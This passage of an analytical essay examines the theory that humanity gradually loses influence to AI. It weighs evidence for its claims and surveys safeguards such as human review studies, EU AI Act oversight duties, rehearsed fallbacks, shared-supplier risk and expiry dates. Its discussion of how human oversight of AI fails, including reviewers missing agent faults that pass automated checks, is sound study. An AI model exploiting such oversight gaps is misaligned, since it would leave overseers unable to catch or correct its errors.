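### Conflict, refusal and reversal

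Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, a loss of influence leads to further losses, and people hardly fight back. He thinks this repeats the mistake of technological determinism, which Winner examined, by treating society as something that technology acts on. In the past, groups who lost out because of new machines often organised against them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s.

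He expects AI to divide societies between people who depend on the industry for a living and people who have lost work or freedom because of it. The European Union, China and the United States may also take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI could change events before such AI exists, a possibility he calls a social singularity. A prediction that humanity will lose control might then alarm people enough that they prevent it.

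This is a good objection to any claim that the process is inevitable, but it is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who say that people can still intervene. They also discuss revolt, though mainly to argue that AI-equipped police could suppress it. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen those in power, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee that humanity will escape this one.

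His own examples suggest that resistance works better when people are needed. British soldiers put down the machine-breakers, who did not stop the mechanisation of their trades. The American screenwriters who struck in 2023 won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed their scripts. If G3 is right, workers will lose this leverage as AI improves, so protest that succeeds now is weak evidence that protest will succeed later.

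The political reaction to AI in 2026 supports Jedlička up to a point. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June suggests that institutions are not passive, but it was brief, and the government's concern was cybersecurity, not jobs or citizens' influence. Jedlička lists union campaigns, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data, but admits that current protests are not large enough to halt the spread of AI. People are willing to resist, but nobody has yet had to withdraw AI from work on which a whole country depends.

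### Evidence, extrapolation and tests

The six claims differ greatly in how much support they have.

| Claim | Evidence today | What remains extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| G1. Institutions can serve people well or badly | Ample historical evidence | Little |
| G2. They serve people partly because they need them | Strikes, mutinies and the growth of public education | That this matters more than law, voting and custom |
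| G3. Less need means less influence | Disputed evidence from oil-rich states | That established democracies would follow the same path |
| G4. AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively | Mostly modest effects, as in social media feeds | The same effect across whole economies and states |
| G5. Failures spread between systems | Corporate lobbying and state propaganda | That they spread faster than people can respond |
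| G6. The loss becomes complete and permanent | None | All of it |

Putting numbers on the final outcome can make it look better supported than it is. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a simulation in which governments lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if they adopt certain safeguards. These periods follow from the equations Sahoo chose, and nobody has observed a government going through such a process, so the simulation cannot establish whether his assumptions are true.

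The theory is also hard to disprove, because rising incomes, regular elections and a lively artistic scene are all compatible with relative disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military systems, researchers need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the proportion of major company decisions they make. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it, but this is a weak proxy because laws were hard to read long before AI. The other measures would show how widely institutions used AI, but not whether people could still overrule it.

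A better test of G3 would be a country where wages had fallen to a small share of income. If its citizens kept their rights, public services and ability to remove governments for a generation, the need for their labor would turn out to matter less than Kulveit and colleagues think. The theory would gain support if the most automated countries became less responsive to their citizens than similar countries that still relied on human workers.

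The most useful evidence about permanence would come from attempts to reverse course. Suppose voters wanted people to take back a public service that AI had run for ten years, and the companies operating the AI objected. A lasting return to human control would count against C2. One failed attempt could have many causes, but repeated failures in rich democracies, despite clear majority support, would be a reason to take C2 much more seriously.

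## Ways to keep reliance reversible

Voters who want people to take a public service back from AI are more likely to succeed if some people can still do the work and read the service's records. Most proposals for keeping reliance reversible try to preserve such conditions in advance. Researchers have tested some of these proposals far more than others, and human review, the most popular, has some of the most discouraging results.

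### Human review

Many laws address uncorrected errors, the subject of premise P2, by requiring a person to check the system's decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress officials' discretion to disagree with it, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research suggests people can't do this reliably.

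An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve every result without reading it. Giving officials real discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of their algorithm's errors.

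Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 per cent of the errors (40) but also reverses 2 per cent of the correct decisions (196), so 356 decisions are now wrong. If she still caught 40 errors, she would have to reverse fewer than one in 245 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. More accurate software makes this harder, because it leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that she might wrongly reverse.

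Newer experiments mostly support Green. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job applicants to interview using simulated AI recommendations. The University of Washington (2025) reports that they chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them about 90 per cent of the time. Bias fell by 13 per cent among people who first took a test of their own unconscious associations, which is useful but leaves most of the bias in place.

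Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found much less deference. They asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each pair, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals picked that one only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. But they followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, and the discriminatory AI turned this into a bias against women.

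The American participants may have deferred more because they were choosing between equally qualified applicants, so following the AI seemed harmless. The European professionals had preferences of their own and money at stake. People did not reliably filter out the bad advice in either experiment.

Reviewers do better when a fault is obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but when faulty code passed those checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. A better display may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that its new design made people faster and more confident at finding an agent's errors but no more accurate. Human review therefore seems weakest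 against persistent failures, which are rarely obvious.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and intervene in the system's operation, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Article 14 also takes some account of automation bias, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains that makers must enable overseers to be aware of it.

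An overseer who knows about automation bias may still have no time to resist it with 200 cases to approve before lunch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law focuses on the makers of AI and does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

The duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the Act with the Omnibus changes in place by late July 2026.

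How much Article 14 achieves will depend on how regulators check compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two methods. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that someone has told the overseers about automation bias and that there is a stop button, or it could watch overseers at work and count how many wrong outputs they catch. An agency could do the second cheaply by slipping 50 cases with known errors into a month's work. If its reviewers caught ten, it would know that their review gave people little protection. The checklist is easier to pass, so firms will probably prefer it.

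### Approval before use and appeals afterwards

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

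Approval is a weak safeguard when the people giving it lack important information. The Australian Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt saw a proposal that did not mention income averaging. Green wants agencies to publish their justifications, which would have helped in this case because a welfare lawyer could have spotted the omission. His plan would help less with a system whose harms appear only after years of use.

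Rights of appeal deal with harm after it has happened. Twelve of the policies that Green surveyed let people ask for human review of an automated decision. He objects that many people don't know they have this right or don't have the time to use it, and that the harm may be done before anyone answers. People can also win their appeals while the rule that harmed them stays in force, as happened in the Robodebt tribunal cases.

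To look for bad rules without waiting for complaints, an agency can have staff decide a random sample of cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the computer's answer. If 5 per cent of decisions were wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 errors, enough to show a pattern. The sample would also give overseers a measure that does not come from the system, which they need to follow Neth's rule of stopping when true value falls.

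### Fallbacks that people can use

P3 concerns the loss of skills and fallbacks. Shelby, a researcher at Oxford, argues that regulators have focused on whether AI is trustworthy and paid too little attention to what happens when it stops working. A bank may have no way to make payments without its AI model, even if the model is accurate, fair and well documented. His framework sorts each use of AI by how important it is to a service and whether the firm could manage without it.

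| Tier | Importance to the service | Could the firm manage without it? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Yes, with another supplier or a reduced service | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | No | Watch in case the use becomes important |
| 4 | Low | Yes | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

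A firm can move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 without changing its software. Shelby gives the example of a company whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed call centre in reserve. If the company cuts back the call centre to save money, it will eventually have too few people to take over, though its records may still list the call centre as the fallback. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and adds that people must also practise using it.

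Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen a million payments a day for fraud. The model holds 2,000 of them for the bank's 20 analysts, who can each check 100 a day. The model then fails for three days. The bank's plan is to return to its old fixed rules, which are cruder and hold 10,000 payments a day.

| State of the fallback | Analysts | Checks per analyst each day | Payments still held after three days |
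|---|---|---|---|
| Written down, but nobody has practised | 20 | 50 | 27,000 |
| Practised, but with no extra staff | 20 | 100 | 24,000 |
| Practised and fully staffed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Practised, and holding only 3,000 larger payments a day | 30 | 100 | 0 |

With the written plan alone, 27,000 payments are stuck, and some of them are people's rent or wages. The backlog won't shrink when the model returns, because the 20 analysts will be fully occupied with the usual 2,000 payments a day. Keeping 80 more analysts all year would solve this, but at £50,000 each they would cost £4 million.

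The last option in the table is much cheaper. The bank lets 7,000 smaller suspicious payments through each day and borrows ten trained people from other departments. If 2 per cent of those payments are fraudulent, at an average of £200 each, the bank loses £28,000 a day, or £84,000 over the three days. Rehearsing lets a bank make this choice calmly in advance and check whether the old rules still catch the frauds criminals now attempt.

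A complete outage is easier to handle because the bank knows about it. Shelby points out that an AI model can also get gradually worse while still answering on time. A bank's lending model might misjudge applicants after the bank starts serving a new kind of customer, and monitoring that only checks whether the model is running would miss this. He recommends testing the model regularly on cases with known answers and deciding beforehand how many mistakes should trigger the fallback. This is harder when an outside company owns the model and may change it without notice.

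The framework is sensible, but Shelby illustrates it with invented examples and has no evidence yet that firms using it recover faster. Its categories also depend on judgement. A manager who wants to avoid a Tier 1 label has a reason to be optimistic about the fallback, and only a rehearsal can show whether the fallback works.

Aviation has more experience of deliberate practice. In 2013 the American regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable speed readings, two of the problems that the crew of Air France 447 faced. They practise in simulators, partly because training in real aircraft has killed people. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines jet crashed near New Orleans while its crew rehearsed a landing with two engines out, killing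 19 people, 13 of them on the ground. Simulators remove that danger, though Bainbridge's point that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated still applies.

### Suppliers that many firms share

A bank can rehearse its own fallback, but it can't stop a supplier from failing hundreds of other firms at once, which is the problem behind P4. Financial regulators have gone furthest in addressing this. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage the risks from technology suppliers. It also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that are critical to the whole sector. In November 2025 they named 19 of these, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

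Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators published the rules for them in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud companies as something commentators expected. Both regimes cover only finance, so they help a hospital or welfare agency that rents the same computers only by making the supplier more reliable for everyone.

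A firm can reduce its dependence on one supplier by having a second, but this helps little if both suppliers rent the same data centre or use the same free software, which a customer usually can't see. Supervisors who collect information from many firms are more likely to notice when several apparently separate suppliers depend on one company.

Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes, as the comparisons of language models showed, but a bank can test for this. Suppose it gives two fraud models 1,000 past frauds, and each misses 50. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only two or three of the frauds. If both miss 30, a criminal who has found a way past one model will often get past the other, and the second adds much less protection than the bank expected.

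The second supplier also needs enough spare capacity to take on new customers. If one company serves 60 per cent of banks and another serves the other 40 per cent, the failure of the larger one could leave the smaller one with two and a half times its usual work. Each bank's backup plan could look sound on its own but fail because the other banks would switch to the same supplier at the same time.

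### Making it easier to leave

The main lesson of P5 is that it is easiest to prepare for leaving a system before adopting it. A benefits agency with 40 offices could install new software in 20 of them, chosen at random, and keep the old method in the others for a year. It would learn how both methods perform, and half of its staff would stay in practice with the old one. This partly solves the problem that people learn nothing about an alternative once they stop using it. The agency would give up half of the expected savings for a year, and the trial would miss harms that take longer to appear. The agency would also have to act on the results, unlike the Australian department that expanded Robodebt without properly evaluating its pilots.

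A contract or law can also give the system an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it. Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes a habit. The US Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance power, in 2001 with an expiry date of 2005, and then kept extending it until 2020. An expiry date would probably not have stopped Robodebt while the government's budget relied on the savings. Expiry dates work better if renewal requires fresh evidence from outside the organisation that runs the system, and if the old method is still available when the decision is due.

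Customers also need to be able to take their data with them. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives users of cloud services rights to move their data to another supplier. Shelby recommends that firms connect their programs to AI models through a common software layer, so that they can replace a model without rewriting everything else. Both measures make it easier to switch suppliers. They do much less for an organisation that wants people to do the work again, because a clerk can do little with data that only a machine can use. Such an organisation also needs records that people can read and a written account of how it makes its decisions.

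The best way to find out whether an organization can stop using an automated system is to stop for a short time. Netflix engineers wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to repair any damage. A hospital should be more careful, but it could run one ward without its AI triage program for a morning, with extra staff on duty, and extend the test if it goes well. A badly run test can harm patients. If the hospital thinks even one morning would be too dangerous, it already depends on the program.

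### Who should pay

These measures cost money that a firm could save by trusting its supplier. Suppose a bank can buy a good fallback for £4 million a year. Without one, it has a 10 per cent chance each year of an outage that would cost the bank £30 million and its customers £20 million. The bank's expected loss is £3 million a year, so it will not buy the fallback. But the combined expected loss to the bank and its customers is £5 million a year, so as a group they would be better off if it did.

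A bank that paid to practise its fallback would have higher costs than its rivals in every year without an outage, which is most years. The same pressure leads the two insurers to drop their checkers. Customers could reward the bank, but they can't easily tell a practised fallback from one that is only documented.

A common rule solves this by making every bank pay, but it should apply only where the harm justifies the cost. If outages happened once in 20 years, the expected loss to the bank and its customers would be £2.5 million a year, and a £4 million fallback would waste money. The expected loss is higher when banks share suppliers, because customers suffer more when they can't turn to another bank. Rules can also make matters worse if they require every firm to buy the same approved product, or if only large firms can afford to comply, leaving fewer suppliers in the market.

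Firms have good reasons to run trials, keep their data portable and avoid tying their programs to one AI model, since these measures save them money when a supplier raises its prices. They need rules mainly where other people would bear much of the loss. Such rules would require fallbacks for critical services. They would also require firms to test whether human reviewers catch errors, because a firm loses little when it wrongly rejects an applicant. Suppliers would have to disclose which companies they depend on, because no single customer is strong enough to demand this.

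Common rules are hardest to apply to governments, which make the rules and are also among the largest users of automated systems. A welfare agency has no competitor to undercut it, so it can keep a fallback without losing business. It may still prefer to save money by not having one, and then only a court, an auditor or a parliament can make it keep one.
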